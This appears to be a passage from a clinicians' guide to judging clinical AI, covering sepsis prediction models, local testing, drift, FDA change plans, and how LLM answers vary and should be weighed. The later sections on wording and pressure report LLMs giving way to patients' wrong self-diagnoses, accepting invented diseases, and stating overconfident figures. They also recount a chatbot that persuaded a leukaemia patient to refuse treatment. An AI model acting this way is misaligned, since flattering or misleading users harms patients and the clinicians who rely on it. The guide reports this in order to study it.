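Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explained the gap between the two sets of figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals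 or patients, though he did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

Epic replied that the Michigan team's low threshold would be expected to produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. But 6 was a threshold that Epic had recommended, and a higher one would have missed even more patients. The choice of threshold also can't explain the area of 0.63, because that measure covers every possible threshold. Epic also pointed to a sample of 11,500 patients in which use of the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis, but that association may reflect other improvements in care made at the same time.

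A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults tested whether the model was picking up on doctors' existing suspicions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, close to chance, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors usually order a blood culture because they already suspect infection, so an alert after that point gives them little new information.

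Michigan's result was in line with those from other hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined results from 11 sites and got an average area of 0.65 for version 1, with hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Vendor figures are sometimes closer to outside results. For Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, the review's average was 0.79 and the company's was 0.80.

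In 2022 Epic released version 2, which uses a different type of model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had tuned it this way. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. It kept most of its accuracy (0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had acted on a suspicion of sepsis.

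The widely quoted 2021 figures no longer describe the current product, but they may still describe the version a particular hospital uses. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1, and 95 used version 2.

A hospital also can't tell from good average results how well a tool will work there. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one of the four health systems would have had to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even at these local thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

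Clinicians using version 2 should also know that it can't give a reliable score in the first hour of care unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases at the setting described as 60% sensitive. When the blood count is still pending in the first hour, the lack of an alert is not evidence against sepsis.

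### How to test a tool locally

The cleanest way to test a tool locally is to run it silently, so that it processes real patients' data but clinicians don't see its output and can't be influenced by it. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, did this with its own trained copy of version 2 before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 198,494 encounters.

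The model's apparent accuracy depended on how the researchers defined sepsis. Three standard definitions, applied to the same patients, gave between 2,366 and 5,832 cases and areas under the curve from 0.85 to 0.94. Apparent accuracy also varied by department. For sepsis within the next eight hours, by the definition used to train the model, the area under the curve was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. An intensive care doctor who knew only the hospital-wide figure would overestimate the tool's accuracy in their unit.

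A hospital that evaluates the software only by patient may seriously underestimate how often it will interrupt staff. In a 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested version 2 silently at three other Massachusetts hospitals, without local tuning. The area was 0.86 when they judged each patient by a single highest score, but 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour, as ward staff would see them. The number of false alerts per true alert was 6 by patient and 24 by hour. The hourly result may be worse than a tuned model would achieve, since Dutta and colleagues' comparable figure was 0.84.

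Departments often try out a tool on a few cases, and it is easy to read too much into the results. If ten patients have a condition and the software detects nine, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 99.7%. This test therefore can't distinguish software that misses almost nobody from software that misses nearly half. Even if the software detected all ten, the interval would still start at 69%.

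Detecting 90 out of 100 patients who have the condition narrows the interval to between 82% and 95%. In the hospitals Tuttle and colleagues studied, sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospitalisations, so finding 100 cases there would take about 3,000 hospitalisations, and finding ten would take about 300.

Subgroups are even more likely to have too few cases to measure accuracy. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions, Dutta and colleagues found only one case of sepsis under one definition, and the area under the curve was 0.04, which would mean the model ranked patients almost perfectly backwards. Under another definition there was also one case, and the area was 0.80. With only one case each, neither figure is a useful measure of the model's accuracy in obstetric patients.

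Small checks are still worth doing because they can expose a gross fault, such as a connection to the wrong laboratory feed or a measurement entered in the wrong units. If software advertised as 90% sensitive finds only three of ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 7% to 65%, which rules out the advertised figure. A small check can give a department reason to stop using a tool, but it can't show that the tool is accurate.

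### How accuracy drifts

A tool's accuracy can drift after a successful local test as the tool, the patients or the hospital changes.

A hospital's mix of patients changes when it opens a trauma unit or a new disease arrives. Abdelqader and colleagues note that models built before the COVID-19 pandemic performed unpredictably during it. Equipment changes too, such as when a laboratory buys an analyser that gives slightly different readings or a radiology department replaces a scanner. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) also lists changes in monitoring technology, documentation and clinical practice.

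Changes in practice can be hard to spot. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so if a hospital began giving them to more patients as a precaution, scores could rise even though sepsis had not become more common. The tool can also influence the clinical decisions used to measure its accuracy. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore help a doubtful case count as sepsis and make the model look more accurate. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after version 2 was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

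Finally, the vendor may change the model itself. A dated version log lets a hospital see whether a fall in accuracy began with an update or with something else, such as a new analyser.

For software that gives probabilities, a hospital can look for drift by comparing the number of observed events with the number expected, which is the sum of the predicted risks. If 1,000 patients have an average predicted risk of 5%, 50 events are expected. If 75 occur, the ratio of observed to expected is 1.5, and the model is underestimating risk. Chance alone would usually produce a count between about 36 and 64, so 75 deserves investigation. On a small ward with four expected events and six observed, the ratio is also 1.5, but chance alone would produce six or more about a fifth of the time.

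This comparison can reveal errors that the area under the curve misses. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes two forms of a model for primary care. When the researchers tested them on 440 patients from a Dutch teaching hospital, both ranked patients well, with areas of 0.80 and 0.84, but underestimated their risks, with ratios of observed to expected cases of 1.4 and 1.5. A mismatch is not surprising, because sepsis was much more common among these patients than one would expect in general practice, and the hospital data used an older definition of it.

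A model can have a ratio near 1 and still be inaccurate. Overestimates in young patients may cancel underestimates in old ones, so the hospital should repeat the comparison for different groups and levels of risk. A model that gave everyone the average risk would also have a ratio of 1 but be useless for choosing whom to treat. The ratio can also fall because staff act on warnings and prevent some of the expected events.

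The method also needs real probabilities. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 from the Epic model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A hospital can instead record at launch the share of patients in each score band who develop sepsis, then watch for changes. Dutta and colleagues took a different approach, recalculating the area under the curve every week. They found no drift, but their study lasted less than six months and the model did not change during it.

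### Changes the US regulator has approved in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including many AI products, before companies may sell them. A company that later makes a significant change normally has to apply again. For AI, which companies may want to retrain regularly, the FDA offers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The company describes its planned changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new review. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

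A plan has three parts. The first lists each intended change, such as retraining on new data. The second describes how the company will develop and test each change and what performance it must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), officials explained that a change avoids a new review only if the plan lists it and the company follows the agreed methods and meets the agreed criteria. If an update misses its performance target, the company can't release it under the plan.

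Plans are optional, so a company without one can still change its device by filing a new application. Companies can also make minor changes that don't require an application. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for software to learn on its own, for new intended uses or for unrestricted replacement of the model.

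Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was updated under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers tested it on a locked set of cases from patients whose data they had not used in training, and had to show it was no worse than the original in subgroups of patients.

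*Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a set of guiding principles, says companies should tell users what a device is for and how it performs before and after each change. The FDA recommends that a device's public summary list the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance each change must reach and how the company will notify users. A hospital can read that summary before buying and decide who will receive the notices and pass them on to clinicians. It should also repeat its local test after a substantial update, because a model can meet the company's targets on its own test cases and still do worse on the hospital's patients.

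The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification unless the provider defined the modification in advance. However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

### When a vendor replaces an LLM between shifts

A vendor can replace a general-purpose LLM overnight. If the vendor does not sell the LLM as a medical device, no authorised plan limits what it may change, and it does not have to show that the new model is at least as good at medicine. The new model may well be better on average, but the hospital's tests covered only the old one.

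The hospital should first find out what has changed. Besides the model, the vendor may have changed the sources the tool searches, its access to patient records, its handling of confidential data or its permitted uses. Staff should also recheck any standard instructions the hospital wrote for the old model, since the new one may respond to them differently.

An LLM's accuracy is harder to recheck than a sepsis score's, because there is no single event to count. A department can instead keep a private set of test cases, based on questions its clinicians ask, with answers that specialists have agreed on. The set should include past failures and cases where the right response is to ask for more information. When the model changes, staff rerun the whole set and compare the old and new answers case by case. If the old model got 90 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 92, the new one may have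 corrected eight errors and introduced six others, which clinicians need to know about.

Each test case needs several runs, because an LLM's answers to the same question can vary. If a model answers a question wrongly one time in ten, running it five times instead of once raises the chance of seeing the error from 10% to 41%. For questions about drug doses or emergencies, where one wrong answer could kill a patient, a department may want many more runs.

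A doctor cannot rerun the department's test cases at the start of a shift, but she can check the model's name or version, if the page displays one, and treat an unannounced replacement as locally untested. Until the department has rerun its cases, she should confirm any answer that affects treatment in a source independent of the LLM, such as the hospital formulary. Hospitals that pay for an LLM have more control and can negotiate for advance notice and a period in which both versions are available, so that they can retest before switching.

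## Reading a probability or a generated answer

Even after a tool has passed its local tests, the clinician still has to turn each output into a decision. She needs to know how often a given type of alert is right, or how high a probability must be before treatment does more good than harm. An LLM's answer usually comes with neither figure, and its fluent, confident wording is weak evidence that it is correct.

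### How often an alert is right

The positive predictive value of an alert is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. In the breast screening example it was about 9%. It depends on the software's sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate, which doctors also call prevalence. As a share of all patients, the correct flags are sensitivity × prevalence and the false flags are (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives:

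positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table works this out for 1,000 patients and software with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%.

| | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 20 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 18 | 180 |
| False flags | 98 | 80 |
| Flagged patients who have the condition | 16% | 69% |
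| Unflagged patients who have the condition | 0.2% | 2.7% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but about five alerts in six are false where the condition is rare, compared with about three in ten where it is common. A doctor who works in both settings should therefore respond differently to the same alert. She should also be less reassured by the absence of an alert where the condition is common, because about one unflagged patient in 37 has it.

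Odds make the calculation easier to do at the bedside. A flag from this software multiplies the odds of the condition by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. At 2% prevalence, the odds go from 1:49 to 9:49, which is a probability of 16%, as before. If a doctor already puts a patient's risk at 50%, the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, and the risk rises to 90%. This works only if her estimate rests on evidence that the software doesn't use. If both rely on the same fever and blood count, she counts that evidence twice.

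A related mistake is to adjust a calibrated probability for prevalence. A well-calibrated 20% from a sepsis model already reflects how common sepsis was among the patients used to calibrate it. A doctor who lowers the figure because sepsis is rare on her ward may be counting that rarity twice.

### When a risk is high enough to treat

Suppose that treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who needs it and does harm H to one who doesn't. If the probability of the condition is p, treating gains p × B on average and costs (1 − p) × H. The gain exceeds the cost when p is above this threshold:

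treatment threshold = H ÷ (H + B)

Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published this rule in 1975, long before hospitals had machine learning to supply the probability.

For example, a doctor who suspects a serious bacterial infection might count the harm of a needless course of antibiotics as 1 unit and the benefit of prompt antibiotics for a real infection as 9. Her threshold for treating is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If she treated 100 patients with a 10% risk, ten would gain 9 units each and 90 would lose 1 unit each, so the total benefit would equal the total harm. If well-calibrated software puts her patient's risk at 16%, she should treat.

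Now suppose the patient is allergic to the usual antibiotic, and the alternative works just as well but can damage the kidneys. If the doctor raises the harm of needless treatment to 3 units, the threshold becomes 3 ÷ 12, or 25%, and the same 16% risk is too low to justify starting the drug at once. She could instead order another blood test or examine the patient again in an hour. Either does little harm, so a much lower risk can justify it.

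The weights are judgements, and patients may have their own views about them. Rough weights are often good enough. If the doctor above had put the benefit at 6 units instead of 9, the threshold would have been 14%, and she would still have treated at 16%.

### Why the vendor's alert threshold may not suit the patient

Any alert threshold implies a ratio of harm to benefit, even if nobody chose the threshold with that ratio in mind. If software alerts at a 30% risk and staff treat only when it alerts, they are acting as if needed treatment helps only a little more than twice as much as needless treatment harms. The doctor with the 10% threshold would get no alert about her patient at 16%.

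Vendors and hospitals also have to limit the number of alerts. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, want hospitals to settle the threshold, the timing of alerts and the expected response in advance. That is sensible for a ward as a whole, but the threshold then depends on staffing as well as medical considerations. The absence of an alert means only that the score is below the threshold. When delay or treatment is unusually risky for a patient, the doctor should look at the score itself if the system shows it.

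The positive predictive value can mislead here too, because it is an average over everyone the software flags. Suppose 20% of flagged patients have sepsis. Those with the highest scores might have a risk of 50%, and those just above the alert cutoff a risk of 8%. A doctor who treats when the risk is at least 10% would treat the first group but not the second, though both triggered the same alert. She needs the hospital's sepsis rate for each band of scores to tell them apart.

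### Averages, subgroups and decimal places

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of infection and 200 of them have one. The model is perfectly calibrated on average. But if half of the patients have weakened immune systems and 150 of the infections occur among them, their true risk is 30%, and the risk for the other half is 10%. A doctor who relied on the model and used a treatment threshold of 25% would treat nobody, and the patients with weakened immunity would miss treatment they needed. With a threshold of 15%, she would treat everyone, half of them needlessly.

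Calibration can also differ between hospitals and may drift over time. Even within the right subgroup, a 20% risk describes patients whose recorded data resemble this patient's. If the doctor sees a spreading rash that nobody has entered in the record, the estimate doesn't account for it.

Software can display a risk as 18.37%, but Velicki and colleagues point out that two decimal places may make a probability look more certain than the data justify. If 36 of 200 similar past patients had the event, the observed risk is 18%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 24%. To justify the second decimal place, developers would need data on more than 200 million similar patients. "Roughly one in five" better reflects the precision of the data. If the treatment threshold lies inside the plausible range, more information about the patient will help the doctor more than extra decimal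 places.

### What an LLM's stated confidence is worth

A clinician can ask an LLM how confident it is, and several studies have compared the replies with the models' accuracy.

In early tests, the confidence that models reported differed little between right and wrong answers. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,965 multiple-choice questions. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. One of the weakest models, Qwen2-7B, got 46% of the questions right and gave slightly higher confidence for its wrong answers. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested typically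 gave a confidence above 80 out of 100, in multiples of five, whether or not the answer was right. The models' token probabilities, which they use to choose each fragment of text, separated right answers from wrong ones better, but doctors can't see them in an ordinary chat window.

Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual accuracy. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 exam questions each, 100 from each of 20 medical subjects. It grouped the answers by stated confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share that were right, and averaged the gaps, so a score of 0 would be perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.060 and GPT-5 scored 0.063, about half of GPT-4o's 0.127. High accuracy did not guarantee good calibration.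 Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, at 90.4%, but was overconfident and came fifth of six on calibration.

The gap also varied widely between subjects. Averaged across the six models, it was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. A doctor who had learned to trust a model's "95% sure" in dermatology could be misled by the same words in answer to a question about screening. Boie and colleagues didn't control for question difficulty, so the subject itself may not be the cause of the differences.

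Multiple-choice exams are also a weak test because the right answer is always on the list. In the preprint *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) first tested GPT-5 on 500 ordinary questions. It got 83% right with an average confidence of 81%, which is good calibration. They then replaced the right option in each question with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, and GPT-4o 38%. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%, but the share of questions it answered wrongly with high confidence rose from 3% to 19%.

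The test was a little unfair, because the questions still contained enough information for an expert to name the missing answer. "None of these" would have been a better option. But doctors often unknowingly pose a similar question when they ask an LLM to choose between two diagnoses and the patient has a third.

A percentage that an LLM writes is therefore a poor number to compare with the treatment threshold. Takahashi (2025), in *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, adds that LLMs may give too little weight to how common diseases are, and may rank a rare disease that closely matches the symptoms above a common one that partly matches them. An LLM's list can remind a doctor of diagnoses to consider, but she should take their probabilities from local figures or a tested risk score.

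### Asking the same question twice

In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) gave six LLMs four short vignettes in spring 2025, running each vignette five times per model in fresh sessions. In one vignette, a man with heart failure has a haemoglobin of 6.9, just under the usual transfusion threshold of 7. Four models mostly recommended a transfusion and two mostly recommended waiting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 each split three to two between the two options across their five runs.

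The researchers chose cases on which doctors also disagree, so a change of answer was not necessarily an error. But a doctor who asked once would have seen a single recommendation with reasons, and no model's output indicated how uncertain these cases were. Asking a second time is only a weak check, because if a model recommends transfusion in 60% of runs, two runs will agree 52% of the time. Five runs will all agree only about 9% of the time, but few doctors will ask five times during a ward round.

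Later studies found more consistency, though under different conditions. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 ethical dilemmas three times each. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same yes-or-no answer in all three runs for 85% of cases, GPT-5 for 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 100%. The researchers had reduced the randomness of the models' word choice by setting their "temperature" to zero, which people using a chat window usually can't do.

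*From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tested LLMs on 730 cancer cases, asking whether a drug suited the tumour's mutations. When each model answered three times at a temperature of 1, its answers agreed in 76% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The overall rate at which each model endorsed unsuitable drugs changed by less than five percentage points between runs. A hospital could therefore measure a stable error rate for an LLM even though the answer for any one patient depended partly on chance.

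The design of the tool also affects how reliable its answers are. *ALLMTS* (2026) tested LLM tools ten times on each of 50 scenarios about how urgently a patient needs care. An LLM with web search changed its answer at least once in 13 of the scenarios. A system that made an LLM work through a written triage guideline gave the right urgency in all ten runs for 47 of them.

A consistent answer can still be wrong or incomplete. OpenEvidence was the only tool in Landon and colleagues' study that never changed its recommendation. It was also the only one that didn't mention the patient's risk of stroke when asked whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran older models 100 times on each case and found no correlation between consistency and diagnostic accuracy.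 Disagreement between runs is a useful warning that the question is a close call or the model is unreliable, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

### How wording and pressure change the answer

Details with no medical meaning can alter an LLM's advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patients' text in nine ways, for example by adding typing errors, extra spaces or dramatic language. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, about 7% of recommendations switched from seeking medical care to managing the problem at home. A clinician who pastes in a patient's message unedited may get advice that is altered in the same way.

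A suggested diagnosis has a stronger effect. LLMs tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, a simulated patient's wrong self-diagnosis reduced accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points in GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and by 39 points in the older GPT-3.5. In those consultations, 81% of GPT-3.5's errors matched the patient's wrong self-diagnosis, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

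*The Patient Is Always Right?*, a preprint by Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed test of current models. Nine LLMs diagnosed 1,391 cases. Another LLM, playing the patient, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis 23% of the time on average, and 32% when that diagnosis was close to the correct one. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions that many people now use, adopted a close but wrong diagnosis in 11% and 16% of conversations, respectively.

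Some models also accepted false premises. When the patient claimed to have a disease the researchers had invented, Gemma-3-27B made it the leading diagnosis half the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 3% of conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Manoranjan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Mo and colleagues replaced the treatment in clinical trial evidence with something absurd. When the replacement was a toxic substance, up to 80% of answers gave no sign that anything was wrong.

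Even when the patient disagreed without naming an alternative, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average. Some of those changes may have been improvements, because many of the cases were hard and the first diagnosis was often wrong. On the easier exam-style cases, however, every model became less accurate when the patient pressed a wrong diagnosis. When that diagnosis was close to the right one, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each fell by about 12 percentage points.

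The users in this experiment were simulated patients, and the models' extended reasoning was switched off. A doctor's hunch might change an LLM's answer less than a patient's insistence does, or it might change it more, since the model may treat the hunch as expert opinion.

### Skilled and unskilled questions

The patient with the bleeding ulcer in Landon and colleagues' study is a 72-year-old woman who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. An endoscopist has sealed the ulcer, and the patient wants to go home. Two doctors might consult the same LLM about her in very different ways.

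| | Unskilled | Skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "She can restart apixaban today, can't she?" | "When should she restart a blood thinner, and what favours earlier or later?" |
| Case data | Age and diagnosis | Also her previous stroke symptoms, kidney function, blood counts, other drugs and what the endoscopist saw |
| Sources | Notes that the answer has references | Opens them and checks that they support the advice for patients like her |
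| Follow-up | "Are you sure?" | "Which findings would argue against this plan, and which have I not given you?" |

The leading question encourages the LLM to agree. The neutral one also lets it set out both sides, which helps in a case where half the models in the study recommended restarting and half waiting. Neutral wording removes only one source of error, though. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared four ways of describing 67 patients with brain aneurysms to three chatbots, varying the emotion and the narrator. None of the four consistently brought the chatbots' advice closer to the specialists'.

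Full case data matter because an LLM may not ask for what is missing. Landon and colleagues kept their vignettes as short as a busy doctor's question and noticed that the models often gave a recommendation without asking for more context. Gilbert + Tobin describe an experiment in which accuracy fell in some cases from 82% to 63% when LLMs had to interview the patient. The review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* found lower accuracy when researchers pasted in unstructured case narratives, because the models did not detect that critical information was missing. Results were better with structured questions and with tools that supplied the relevant guideline. Patient details, however, belong only in a system the hospital has approved for confidential data.

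References need checking because an LLM may invent them, as Takahashi warns, or misreport real ones. Manoranjan and colleagues recount the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 a chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son consulted two researchers whose study the chatbot had cited, and both contradicted the chatbot. Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late to save him.

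A study may be real and accurately reported but still not apply to the patient. In another of Landon and colleagues' vignettes, the question was whether a woman at high risk of stroke needed a substitute blood thinner around a procedure. Every model's answer cited or alluded to guidance that generally advises against using a substitute. Only Grok 3's answer mentioned that her risk was higher than that of the patients in the main trial.

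Asking an LLM "Are you sure?" expresses doubt without adding evidence. In Manoranjan and colleagues' experiment, disagreement without evidence led the models to abandon between 27% and 94% of the diagnoses they had given their highest confidence rating, depending on the model. After a neutral follow-up question, seven of the nine models abandoned no more than 11%. If an LLM changes its answer when challenged, the doctor has learned little about whether the first answer was right.

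The clinician can ask the LLM what would contradict its answer, then check for those findings outside the conversation. If the LLM lists black stools or a falling blood count as reasons not to restart apixaban, she can ask the patient about their stools and look up the latest blood count. The LLM may leave out the finding that matters most, so she should add her own to the list. If she finds evidence against the plan, she can give it to the LLM, and any change in its answer will then at least have a clinical reason behind it.

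## Weighing the AI's answer against one's own judgement

A clinician who consults an AI usually has her own opinion or soon forms one. If the AI's answer matches hers, she has to decide how much more confident to be, and if it differs, which answer to act on. Both decisions depend on how accurate each answer is and how much the two rely on the same evidence.

### Combining two opinions in odds

A likelihood ratio is the number by which a finding multiplies the odds of a condition. It is the share of patients with the condition who have the finding, divided by the share of patients without the condition who have it. A flag from software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ratio of 9, as in the earlier example.

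Suppose 10% of patients sent for a lung scan have a clot, which is odds of 1:9. A radiologist finds one scan suspicious, and her suspicious readings are four times as common in patients with a clot as in patients without. The odds become 4:9, a risk of 31%. The software also flags the scan, and its flags are nine times as common in patients with a clot as in patients without. If its errors are independent of hers, the odds become 36:9, a risk of 80%.

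But the radiologist and the software examined the same image, so their errors may well overlap. She needs the software's ratio among scans she already finds suspicious. If that ratio is 2 instead of 9, the odds are only 8:9 and the risk is 47%.

The table shows how this can happen among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a clot. In both columns, the radiologist suspects a clot in 80% of the scans that have one and 20% of those that don't, and the software flags 90% of the scans with a clot and 10% of those without.

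| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a clot that the radiologist finds suspicious | 80 | 80 |
| Number of these that the software flags | 72 | 72 |
| Scans without a clot that the radiologist finds suspicious | 180 | 180 |
| Number of these that the software flags | 18 | 81 |
| Share of doubly suspicious scans that show a clot | 72 of 90 (80%) | 72 of 153 (47%) |

The software raises 90 false flags in each column, but in the right-hand column, 81 of them fall on scans that also misled the radiologist. Even if she hadn't read the scan, a flag would have meant a 50% risk. When errors overlap this heavily, a second opinion adds no information.

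If the software doesn't flag a scan that she finds suspicious, the risk of a clot falls from 31% to about 5% if its errors are independent of hers, or to between 7% and 8% if they share errors. Either risk may still be too high to rule out a clot without another test.

A hospital can estimate the adjusted ratio from past scans if its radiologists recorded their readings before seeing the software's output. A doctor at the bedside can't calculate it, but she can try to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the AI's answer draws on something she overlooked, such as an old scan, she should change her estimate more than if it relies on findings she has already weighed.

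### How radiologists departed from this rule

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how 227 professional radiologists combined an AI's probability estimates with their own. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients, some with no other information and others with the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history or both. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that analyses only the X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

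The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%. A patient's history can help clarify an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray may be pus from pneumonia, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

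The average effect was flat because the AI's probabilities helped in some cases and did harm in others. They helped when they were close to zero, and did harm when they were in the middle of the range or when the radiologist, working alone, had been confident that the condition was absent. More evidence would not make radiologists worse on average if they combined it correctly, so these radiologists must have been combining it wrongly.

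To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model with one weight for each source:

log of final odds = b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + d × log of the odds from one's own reading

A radiologist who followed the rule would have b and d both equal to 1 and would adjust the AI's ratio for overlap. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26, d was 0.88, and there was no adjustment for overlap. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect, and treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves.

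These two mistakes can cancel out. In the lung scan example, a radiologist using the estimated weights would move from 31% to about 46%. That is far too low if the errors are independent, but very close to correct if the overlap cuts the flag's ratio to 2.

In other cases the radiologist adjusts her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's risk at 50% while the AI puts it at 30%. If she treats the AI's figure as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate, because 30% is well above 10%. With the estimated weights, it would rise from 50% to about 59%. But if both estimates come from the same faint shadow, the AI's lower figure may be a reason to reduce hers. The radiologists in the experiment made this kind of mistake. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, those who could see it gave higher estimates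 than those who could not, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

On average, these radiologists relied too little on the AI, yet its uncertain predictions still led them to make errors. Agarwal and colleagues first released the results in 2023. The radiologists had only brief training on the tool, including 50 example cases, and more practice might have changed how they weighed its predictions against their own judgement.

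Later work suggests that this tendency is common but not fixed. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports automation neglect both in its own experiment on AI recommendations and in the radiologists' data. Still, about 48% of Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists improved with AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would improve, but according to Agarwal and colleagues' summary of Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), those with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

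Radiologists may come to accept AI findings more often as they use the software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans from a hospital system as it introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year, though some individuals still rejected half. Agreement rates can't show whether the radiologists had learned when the software was right or were checking it less carefully. Patients' death rates did not change, but they are an imprecise measure of whether individual readings were correct.

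### Two trials of GPT-4

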